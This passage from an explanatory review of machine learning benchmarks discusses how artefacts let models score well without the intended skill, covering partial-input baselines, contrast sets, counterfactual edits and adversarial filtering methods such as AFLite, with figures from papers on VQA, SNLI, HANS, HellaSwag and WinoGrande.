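| A rule that gives the most common answer for each type of question | 37.5% |
| People who saw only the question | 40.8% |
| The best model given only the question | 50.4% |
| The best model given the question and the photograph | 57.8% |
| People who saw both | 83.3% |

Seeing the photograph added 7 points to the best model's score and 42 points to people's. Without the photograph, the model did better than people, probably because it had learned which answers were common in this dataset, while people could rely only on common sense.

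*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes some of these patterns. Tennis was the answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one in the picture.

To weaken these patterns, Goyal and colleagues built a second version of the test. For each question, they showed a worker 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still applied but had a different answer. A model that ignores the photographs must give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph (a banana that isn't yellow, for example, is hard to find), and in about 9% of the new pairs, both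 photographs still had the same answer.

A question-only model trained on the original data scored 48.2% on the original test and 41.4% on the balanced one. A model that also used the photographs, the winner of a 2016 competition, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. After training on the balanced data, the two models scored 43.0% and 59.1%, so the advantage of seeing the photograph grew from 12 points to 16. But 43.0% is far above the 24.0% for always answering "yes". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) points out that answer patterns learned from the training data still help on the balanced test.

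### Sentences that gave away their own labels

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large test of this task. They saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

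In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, although the most common label accounted for 34.3%. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets where the most common label accounted for about 35%.

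The workers' habits explain much of this. An easy way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that they are asleep, or that nobody is there. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that every SNLI hypothesis with "Nobody" was a contradiction, as were 88% of those with "sleeping". To write something true, workers often made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or an exact number to "at least" some smaller one. For neutral hypotheses they added details such as a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, because the example workers saw turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors".

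Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of baseline on ten datasets, and on six it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows seven of the ten. The MultiNLI figures come from its development set because its test labels were not public.

| Dataset | How its makers got the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
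| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled in automatically | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Exam answers turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| FN+ | Words replaced in the premise | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

Some clues came from grammar or knowledge about the world rather than habits of writing. In FN+, replacing a word with an unsuitable one often produced an ungrammatical sentence, so bad grammar suggested that the hypothesis didn't follow. In SPR, the baseline could correctly label a hypothesis calling experts sentient as true and one calling a campaign sentient as false. That knowledge would remain useful outside the test. A high score therefore shows that a model can answer without the premise, but someone still has to look at the items to find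 out whether it relied on an artefact.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that replacing the workers with language models did not remove the clues, since hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on the models' hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share some writing patterns.

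### Scores on easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy items, which their baseline had labelled correctly, and hard items, which it had mislabelled. They scored three leading models of the time, all of which took both sentences as input.

| Model | All SNLI items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
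| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

Each model scored at least 20 points lower on the hard items. The three models stayed in the same order, but DIIN's lead over DAM grew from 1.8 points to 3.3. The easy items had raised the models' scores and narrowed the gaps between them.

*HypoNLI* (2020), which divided items by word patterns instead, gives an example of a hard one. The premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing his head and arm through a toilet seat, and the hypothesis mentions a gentleman with "no chest hair". The hypothesis follows from the premise according to its label, but 82.7% of training hypotheses with "no" were contradictions. (A bare chest can of course have hair on it, so some hard items may be hard because the label is doubtful.)

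The score on hard items should not replace the overall score as an estimate of ability, because hard items are disproportionately those on which the artefact points to the wrong answer. In Sample 1, the hard projects would be those that the artefact-only rule gets wrong, and model B would score 40% on them, well below its true accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues similarly point out that removing all contradictions containing "no" from the training data would create a new artefact, because the word would then appear mostly in the other two classes. They suggest balancing artefacts across the labels instead.

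### Multiple-choice tests answered from the options alone

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, and the options themselves can contain clues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training questions, they trained the model on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

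| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMLU draws on human exams and gives four options per question. MMLU-Pro gives ten, and a language model wrote the extra wrong ones. Models shown only the options scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, although having more options should make guessing harder. MMMU-Pro asks about images, so its options-only baseline was given neither the question nor the image.

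These scores show what a model can learn from the options through training. Without that training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues gave it only the options and asked it to choose. Prompting is closer to how people normally run these tests, but it can miss clues that a model would learn to use in a developer's next round of training. A prompted model may also succeed by inferring the missing question from the options. Chandak and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues in which models did this.

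To see whether the answer options affect rankings, Chandak and colleagues removed them and had 17 models answer in their own words. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one. They used only questions that two people had judged specific enough to have a single answer without the options, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points and the best model got 60%. Rankings also changed, with R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropping considerably on MMLU-Pro and some small proprietary models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moving up.

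The changes in ranking can't all be attributed to clues in the options. A model that sees the options can also rule some out, check its calculation against them or make a lucky guess, and models may differ in how much they gain from this. The experiment shows that a multiple-choice ranking can poorly predict how well models answer open questions, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from artefacts.

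Partial-input baselines have also exposed problems in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some benchmarks test whether the step that made an agent fail can be identified. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that guessing from a step's position alone could match the label for up to 88% of the failures in one set of 34. Replaying the run could confirm that a particular step was decisive in only 11.1% of failures on the benchmark τ-bench. The labels for the rest follow a convention and usually mark the point where the agent gave up, which tends to be the last step. Guessing by position did little better than chance on the confirmed cases.

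### A failed baseline does not prove that a test is clean

Feng and colleagues showed that a test can pass this check and still be trivial. They made three copies of each SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence three times with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, but a model given both sentences can read the label from the premise.

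A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so they devised another that neither baseline can detect. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Either word alone could appear with any of the three labels, but the pair identified the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such clues in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one case the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said a boy was crying. In the training data, people near cameras tend to be smiling, so the model answered "contradiction". Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a human reader and call the pattern an artefact. That seems right for this example,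 but a noun from the premise is also real evidence about the scene, so some of the 4.5-point gain may be legitimate.

A baseline can also miss a shortcut because it is too weak. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, and the filtering was meant to reduce such problems. Models prompted with only the answer options do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

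Sometimes the model's weakness is a lack of knowledge. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on text from MMMU, the image-based test from which MMMU-Pro was derived. The model's score without the images hardly changed. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to knowledge from its original training. An evaluator who had tried only the small model might have concluded that the questions required the images.

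### A successful baseline does not prove that full models use the shortcut

A full model sees the whole item, so it may have learned something better than the clues a partial-input baseline has to rely on. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct, leaving the clue in the hypothesis unchanged. They found that full models could predict the new label even when the hypothesis contained a strong clue to the old one, and concluded that training on data with artefacts does not stop a model from learning to use the premise.

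The scores on hard items support this. The full models got about 70% of these items right, which they could hardly have done from the baseline's clues alone, because the baseline scores zero on them by definition. Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the 20-point drop that the models relied heavily on artefacts, but the drop is compatible with partial reliance on those clues, and with the hard items being harder for other reasons.

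The evidence that models rely on spurious correlations is stronger for questions about photographs. Goyal and colleagues tested a full model on pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. The model gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of the pairs. Some of those errors may have come from failing to distinguish the photographs, because the researchers had used the same kind of image-processing network as the model's to select similar ones. But after training on balanced data, the model gave identical answers in only 49.4% of the pairs, so the answer patterns in the original training data probably caused some of the errors.

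Even a shortcut that no current model uses can cause trouble later. The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that developers trying to raise their scores will eventually find the easiest way to do it. If one model then relies on the shortcut more than another, the benchmark can rank them wrongly. This is a good reason to fix a test before releasing it, but dismissing a score that a model has already earned requires evidence about the model itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an agent went wrong, gets this evidence by moving one clue in the record of the agent's run and leaving the error where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the clue must be the cause.

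## Changing one feature at a time, from 2018

Moving one clue while leaving everything else in place creates a controlled pair, which is two versions of a test item that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise alike. If only the artefact changes and the model's answer changes with it, the model is reacting to the artefact, which an average score on a confounded sample can't reveal. (A model whose answers vary at random can also answer the two versions differently, so evaluators should run each version several times.)

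The idea of changing one feature at a time is older than machine learning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, trace it to linguists who compared words that differ in a single sound. By 2018, researchers were testing language models for social bias with sentences that differed only in a person's gender.

### The consistency score

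Suppose an evaluator rewrites each of the 200 projects in Sample 1 as an early-stage version and a mature version, without changing the right answer. The consistency score is the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right. The artefact-only rule predicts failure for one version and success for the other, so it always gets exactly one right.

| | Accuracy on Sample 1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
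| Model A | 75% | 50% to 75% |
| Model B | 76% | 30% to 40% |
| Artefact-only rule | 90% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

The ranges hold if each model is as accurate on rewritten projects as on real ones. B correctly classifies only 10% of successful projects in their early versions, so it gets at most 10% of those pairs right. For failing projects the limit is 70%, its accuracy on the mature versions. Half of the projects succeed, so B's consistency is at most 40%. A is more consistent than B wherever the two models fall in their ranges, even though B scored a point higher on the original sample.

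Evaluators can also do the reverse, keeping the artefact and changing the right answer. For example, they could rewrite a failing early-stage project as a promising one that is still early-stage. The artefact-only rule gives both versions the same answer, so it again gets exactly one of them right.

### Word overlap held constant

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) varied the correct answer while keeping the artefact, which was word overlap in natural language inference. When a hypothesis in MultiNLI's training data uses only words from the premise, it usually follows from that premise. They counted 2,158 items that fit this pattern and 261 that contradict it. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although the two premises contain the same words.

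McCoy and colleagues built a test, HANS, in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. They wrote 30 sentence templates, half of which produce hypotheses that follow from the premise, and generated 1,000 items from each. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. An overall average would have been close to 50%, which would have looked like guessing even though the models were nearly always answering that the hypothesis followed.

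People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did not make the same kind of error as the models. Online workers were right on 75% of the items where the hypothesis followed and 77% of those where it didn't, and three linguists averaged 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar items to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the failure came more from the original training data than from the models' design. But the improvement didn't always carry over to templates missing from the added data. BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, scored 0% on one such template, passive sentences from which the hypothesis did follow.

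HANS may also exaggerate how badly models do on ordinary text. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) compared HANS with MultiNLI items that have high word overlap.

| Model | HANS, follows | HANS, doesn't follow | MultiNLI, follows | MultiNLI, doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

He points out that constructed items can introduce features that were rare in the model's training data. A model may fail because it relies on word overlap or because it can't handle the unfamiliar sentences, and the HANS score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

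### Real texts with the answer reversed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to edit real film reviews, turning negative ones positive or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. One edit changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from three stars out of ten to eight. Each review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

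A linear classifier that weighs individual words, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on their edited versions. It had learned to associate words such as "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones, and the workers had left those words in place. A small neural network fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, but BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

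Workers also edited items from SNLI. For each hypothesis, they wrote two new premises, one to make each of the other two labels correct. A hypothesis-only model had scored 69.0% on the original items. Its answer can't change when only the premise does, so it should get both new items wrong for those 69% of hypotheses, and one of the two right for the other 31%. That predicts a score of 15.5%, and the model scored 15.4%. BERT, which was given both sentences and trained on all of SNLI, fell from 90.4% to 54.3%. It was clearly using the premise, but much less reliably than its original score suggested.

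### Contrast sets written by experts

Gardner and colleagues recommended that the makers of a test edit it themselves, since they know best what skill it should measure. Experts made small edits to items from ten existing tests. The edits usually changed the right answer but were meant to preserve any artefacts. The experts worked without seeing models' answers, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model counts as consistent on a set only if it answers every item in it correctly.

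| Test | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

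The researchers also took four of the tests themselves, on items that others had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items were not much harder for people.

The consistency scores are not comparable across tests, because a model has to get more items right in a larger set. NLVR2 has about two edited items for each original. With the accuracies in the table, a model whose errors were independent would get roughly 28% of the sets entirely right, so the actual score of 30.1% adds little to what the drop in accuracy shows. The result for UD English is more informative. In "demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded", but in "demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". Guessing between the two words would get both items right in 25% of such pairs. The parser's score of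 17.3% suggests that it usually attached both phrases to the same word.

Some of the edits to DROP added reasoning steps, which could have lowered the score without exposing an artefact. But the model scored 67.5 on those items and 47.3 on items where the experts changed the order of events. In the original test, questions about which event came first usually followed the order of the text. The score therefore fell more on the edits that broke a known pattern.

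### Images with and without a misleading feature

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, examined models' errors to find spurious features instead of guessing them in advance. They started with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of its suggestions. In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day and the model answers that it is raining.

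For each suggested feature, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. They retained the 124 features for which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present. With so few images, a feature that had no effect would still pass this test about 35% of the time, assuming each model was right on half of the images and errors were independent. But 64% of the candidates passed, so most of the 124 features probably did mislead a model.

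The finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original images and the 1,240 generated images with the misleading features. The best of 15 models scored 35.0% on the originals, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because GPT-4o had answered the question about every original incorrectly. On the generated images the best score was 50.5%, compared with 85.1% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The ordinary questions may be easier, though, so the comparison isn't controlled. A comparison with the matching images without the feature would be fairer, but Yang and colleagues used those images only to select the features.

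Training Llama-3.2-11B on some of the generated images raised its score on original images with other misleading features from 41.6% to 80.0%, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for much of their normal performance. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in that training set.

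### Faults planted in grant proposals

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) edited grant proposals to test whether models notice a change in quality. Because such documents are confidential, they had only six, all submitted to a British research council. They devised 42 faults, such as an inflated budget, a missing team member or an impossible timetable, and applied them to the proposals one at a time. Three language models then judged whether each AI-written review had criticised the fault or an obvious consequence of it.

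The reviews identified 21.2% of the faults. The detection rate was highest (41%) for mismatches between a proposal and the funding call, which Thorne and colleagues created by editing the call. It was lowest (6%) for unclear writing, and no review pointed out when an acronym's explanation had been removed. These results come from one small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, so they don't show what the strongest models can do.

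Reviewing the proposal in sections found 29% of the faults, compared with 17% for reading it all at once or for combining reviews from five invented personas. But the section-by-section reviews also gave scores about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale. Every edit in the study was a fault, so a harsher reviewer had more chances to be right. The judges had instructions to ignore generic criticism, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. Harmless edits, such as rewording a paragraph, would have shown how often each system complained without cause. (A benchmark for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users, lacks a similar comparison.)

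The section-by-section scores were at least more repeatable. About half of their variation reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for reading everything at once and 11% for the personas. With those last two methods, a single pair of scores would be weak evidence of whether an edit had mattered.

### Edits that introduce a new clue

Editors' writing habits can also leave patterns in the text. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, BERT distinguished original film reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The versions therefore differed in more than whether the review was positive, and some of the fall in models' scores may come from the unusual style of the edited text.

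An edit does more damage if it changes the artefact along with the answer. For example, inserting "not" is an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise. A model that labels every hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction can then get both versions right without using the premise. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found this problem in the edited SNLI data. Among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions made up 52% of the original sample and 66% of the edited data. Among items with more than 90% word overlap between premise and hypothesis, the share in which the hypothesis followed from the premise rose from 66% to 77%.

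Models trained on the edited data also did worse on items where a negation word did not signal a contradiction. They scored 49.6% and 55.7% on two sets of such items, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found no advantage in training on edited items, but still saw value in expert edits for testing. If an artefact is known, evaluators can catch this problem by tabulating the artefact against the right answer after editing, as a table of stage against outcome exposes the skew in Sample 1.

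### Features that can't change alone

He distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the answer from those that contribute to it. Replacing the film's title in a review doesn't affect whether the review is positive, but removing "not" usually changes what a sentence means.

A project's stage is often closer to the second kind. A mature project may have customers and revenue, which are part of the evidence that it will succeed, and an editor who rewrites it as early-stage has to delete them. If a model then predicts failure, the prediction may be reasonable given the weaker evidence. An expert can still judge whether an edited review is positive, but the rewritten project is invented and has no real outcome to check the prediction against.

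Evaluators can still vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the polish of the description. They can also compare a model's predictions with real success rates, which have to come from the target population. In the worked example, half of the early-stage projects and half of the mature ones succeed in that population, but B predicts success for 10% of early-stage projects and 50% of mature ones. In Sample 1, only 10% of early-stage projects succeed, so B's 10% would look correct.

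### Features nobody thought to change

A good result on one kind of edit may not carry over to another. Joshi and He trained a model on SNLI items that workers had edited by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on new items with insertions but 55.0% on items with changed negations. A model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3% on those negation items. Workers can also reverse the same answer in many ways. When two workers edited the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25%.

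Gardner and colleagues therefore warn that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm that a model has the intended skill. Yang and colleagues widened the search by starting from errors, but this approach still misses any feature that didn't mislead GPT-4o or that neither GPT-4o nor the reviewers recognised. Some researchers argue that no dataset can be balanced on every feature.

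## Choosing test items by what a model gets wrong, from 2018

An editor can only change a feature that someone has noticed. In 2018, researchers began using models to remove clues that nobody had identified, a method they called adversarial filtering. They use a filter model's successes or failures to choose which items stay in a benchmark, or which wrong answers stay in an item.

### Replacing wrong answers that a model can spot

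Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with a test of everyday reasoning. A model reads the start of a video caption, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano, and picks the most likely of four endings. The right ending usually comes from the real caption. People who write wrong endings tend to leave clues in them, as the SNLI workers did, so a language model wrote 1,023 candidates for each caption instead. The filtering then went as follows:

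1. Give each caption nine of its candidate wrong endings.
2. Split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train the filter model on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, find wrong endings that the filter model rates below the real one, and swap two per caption for unused candidates that it rates higher.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the filter model's accuracy stops falling.

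The filter combined four simple models based on stylistic features, such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. After workers had checked the endings, people answered 88% of the questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered less than 60% correctly.

BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. To find out why, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) trained and tested it on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. The simple filter had removed only the clues that simple models could use. Even with BERT as the filter model, accuracy on SWAG's candidates levelled off at about 75%, because the candidates were too unlike real captions for any selection to hide the difference. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

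HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. This gap came from human checking as well as filtering. On the video captions, before workers checked the filtered endings, BERT scored 25.5% and people only 60%, because many of the "wrong" endings that passed the filter also seemed plausible to people. Replacing such endings over several rounds raised people's score to 94%. BERT-Large scored 51.7% on the finished caption questions.

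Clues that BERT could not use may still help a stronger model. Six years later, Chandak and colleagues trained a model that saw only the answer options, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag.

### AFLite: removing the most predictable items

SWAG's method needs a large supply of machine-written answers, and the filter has to be retrained in every round. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a method that needs less computation and deletes whole items. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. Workers wrote the items in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ has less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, and changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel.

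The workers produced about 53,000 valid items, which the researchers filtered in six steps:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on 6,000 of the items and then discarded those items.
2. They used this model to convert each of the other 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding. Each trained on a different random set of 10,000 items and then predicted the answers to the rest.
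4. They gave each item a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. They deleted the 500 items with the highest scores, provided that the scores were at least 75%.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 items qualified for deletion.

This left 12,282 items. Each prediction is for an item the classifier did not train on, so memorising doesn't help. A high score means the answer follows a pattern also found in other items.

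In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The positive word goes with the toy the monkey loves. No single word reveals the answer, so a search for suspicious words would probably miss the pattern. But people generally find the things they love exciting, so the pattern probably holds outside the test too. AFLite deletes predictable items whether the pattern behind them is an artefact or a real regularity.

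Filtering can also weaken a protection the test already had. When both sentences of a pair are present, any clue in the words they share appears once with each answer, so it can't favour either. AFLite often deleted only one of the two sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half.

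People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande, and the best model in 2019 scored 79.1%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, below the 91.2% reached by an earlier system, UNICORN. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* attributes little of UNICORN's score to progress in common sense.

### What the filter removes and what it leaves

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI with RoBERTa as the filter. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The filter had also cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but a model trained on a random 92,000 scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains only about four of the 30 points. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. AFLite had therefore removed many of the clues in the hypotheses, although nobody had specified those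 clues in advance.

Training on filtered data gave further evidence that the deleted items contained artefacts. Le Bras and colleagues trained one model on all of SNLI and another on the third of it that a milder filter kept. They tested both on HANS items where high word overlap wrongly suggests that the hypothesis follows from the premise. The model trained on filtered data did better on all three sentence patterns. On one of them, it scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on all of SNLI.

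But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the filter removed some items that were merely easy and left a set with a larger share of doubtful labels. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge the loss of easy items as a possible limitation.

AFLite can also leave known clues in place. *Judging by the Cover* compared it with a filter aimed at six surface features of TruthfulQA's answers, with each filter keeping 476 pairs. A classifier using surface features separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the targeted filter, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison favours the targeted filter, which was designed to remove the kind of feature the classifier uses. But it does show that AFLite does not replace checking for artefacts that evaluators already know about.

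### How a score of 0% can become 70%

Filtering on a model's errors creates a sampling bias even if the original items had no artefacts. In an example from shash42, a benchmark's makers test a leading model and keep only the 30% of items it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. A new model that is no better, but whose errors are independent of the first one's, scores 70%.

Suppose two models each score 70% on 1,000 items, and the test makers keep only the 300 that the first model got wrong. The second model gets 70% right on any group of items chosen without regard to its own errors, so it gets 210 of the 300 right.

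Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, the second model's score is:

score on the kept items = 0.7 × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 it scores 35%, which could still look like a breakthrough on a benchmark where the previous best was zero. shash42 accepts that errors aren't independent in practice and that many of the deleted items may really have been easier, but worries that scores on such benchmarks will rise faster than models' abilities. shash42 advises benchmark makers to work out what makes the kept items harder and whether that difference is what they want to measure.

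The first model's score can also rise if its answers vary between attempts, because failures caused by bad luck won't all recur. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a set of mathematics problems chosen by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. The average solve rate was 52.2% in those attempts and 55.2% when the researchers measured it again over 128 attempts. The shift is small, probably because they were looking for problems of medium difficulty. Keeping only failures selects much more strongly for bad luck.

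### Whether filter models lose ground to their rivals

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how this kind of filtering affects model rankings. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models separately, then scored all 18 models on every filtered version. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for all of them. On MultiNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

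Models did disproportionately badly when the filter was built from the same pretrained model. Nearly all of them fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose, though the weakest had no room to fall. The researchers had trained the filter and the tested model separately for the task, so the penalty doesn't come only from reusing the same answers. Models with the same pretraining probably get the same items wrong.

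Rankings also varied from filter to filter when the filter was unrelated to the tested models. Some of this variation may be noise, because under the strongest filters all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MultiNLI and SNLI, where a few answers can change a model's rank. With stronger filters, the original annotators had also disagreed about the label on a larger share of the items left, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most doubtful items. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model's own score to show how hard a test is, but they still consider filtering a viable way to build hard tests, a view other researchers dispute.

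A filter model can be penalized without dropping in the ranking. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag and still had the highest score. The results of Le Bras and colleagues on SNLI show how this can happen.

| Model tested | All of SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
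| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

BERT trails RoBERTa by 9.6 points when BERT is the filter, but by only 4.2 or 5.6 points when another model is. ESIM likewise trails BERT by 13.2 points when ESIM is the filter, compared with 7.6 and 5.1. The models stay in the same order throughout, because RoBERTa's lead survives even its own filter. (The filtered versions also differ in difficulty and in the amount of training data, so the penalty may not account for all of these differences.)

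Makers of newer benchmarks often use a panel of models and drop the questions that too many of them answer correctly. Using a panel reduces the penalty on each member but doesn't remove it. Suppose four models are each right half the time, with independent errors, and the makers keep questions that at most one model answers correctly. Of every 16 questions, they keep on average one that every model gets wrong and four that only one model gets right. Each panel member then answers one of those five questions correctly and scores 20%, while an equally good model outside the panel scores 50%.

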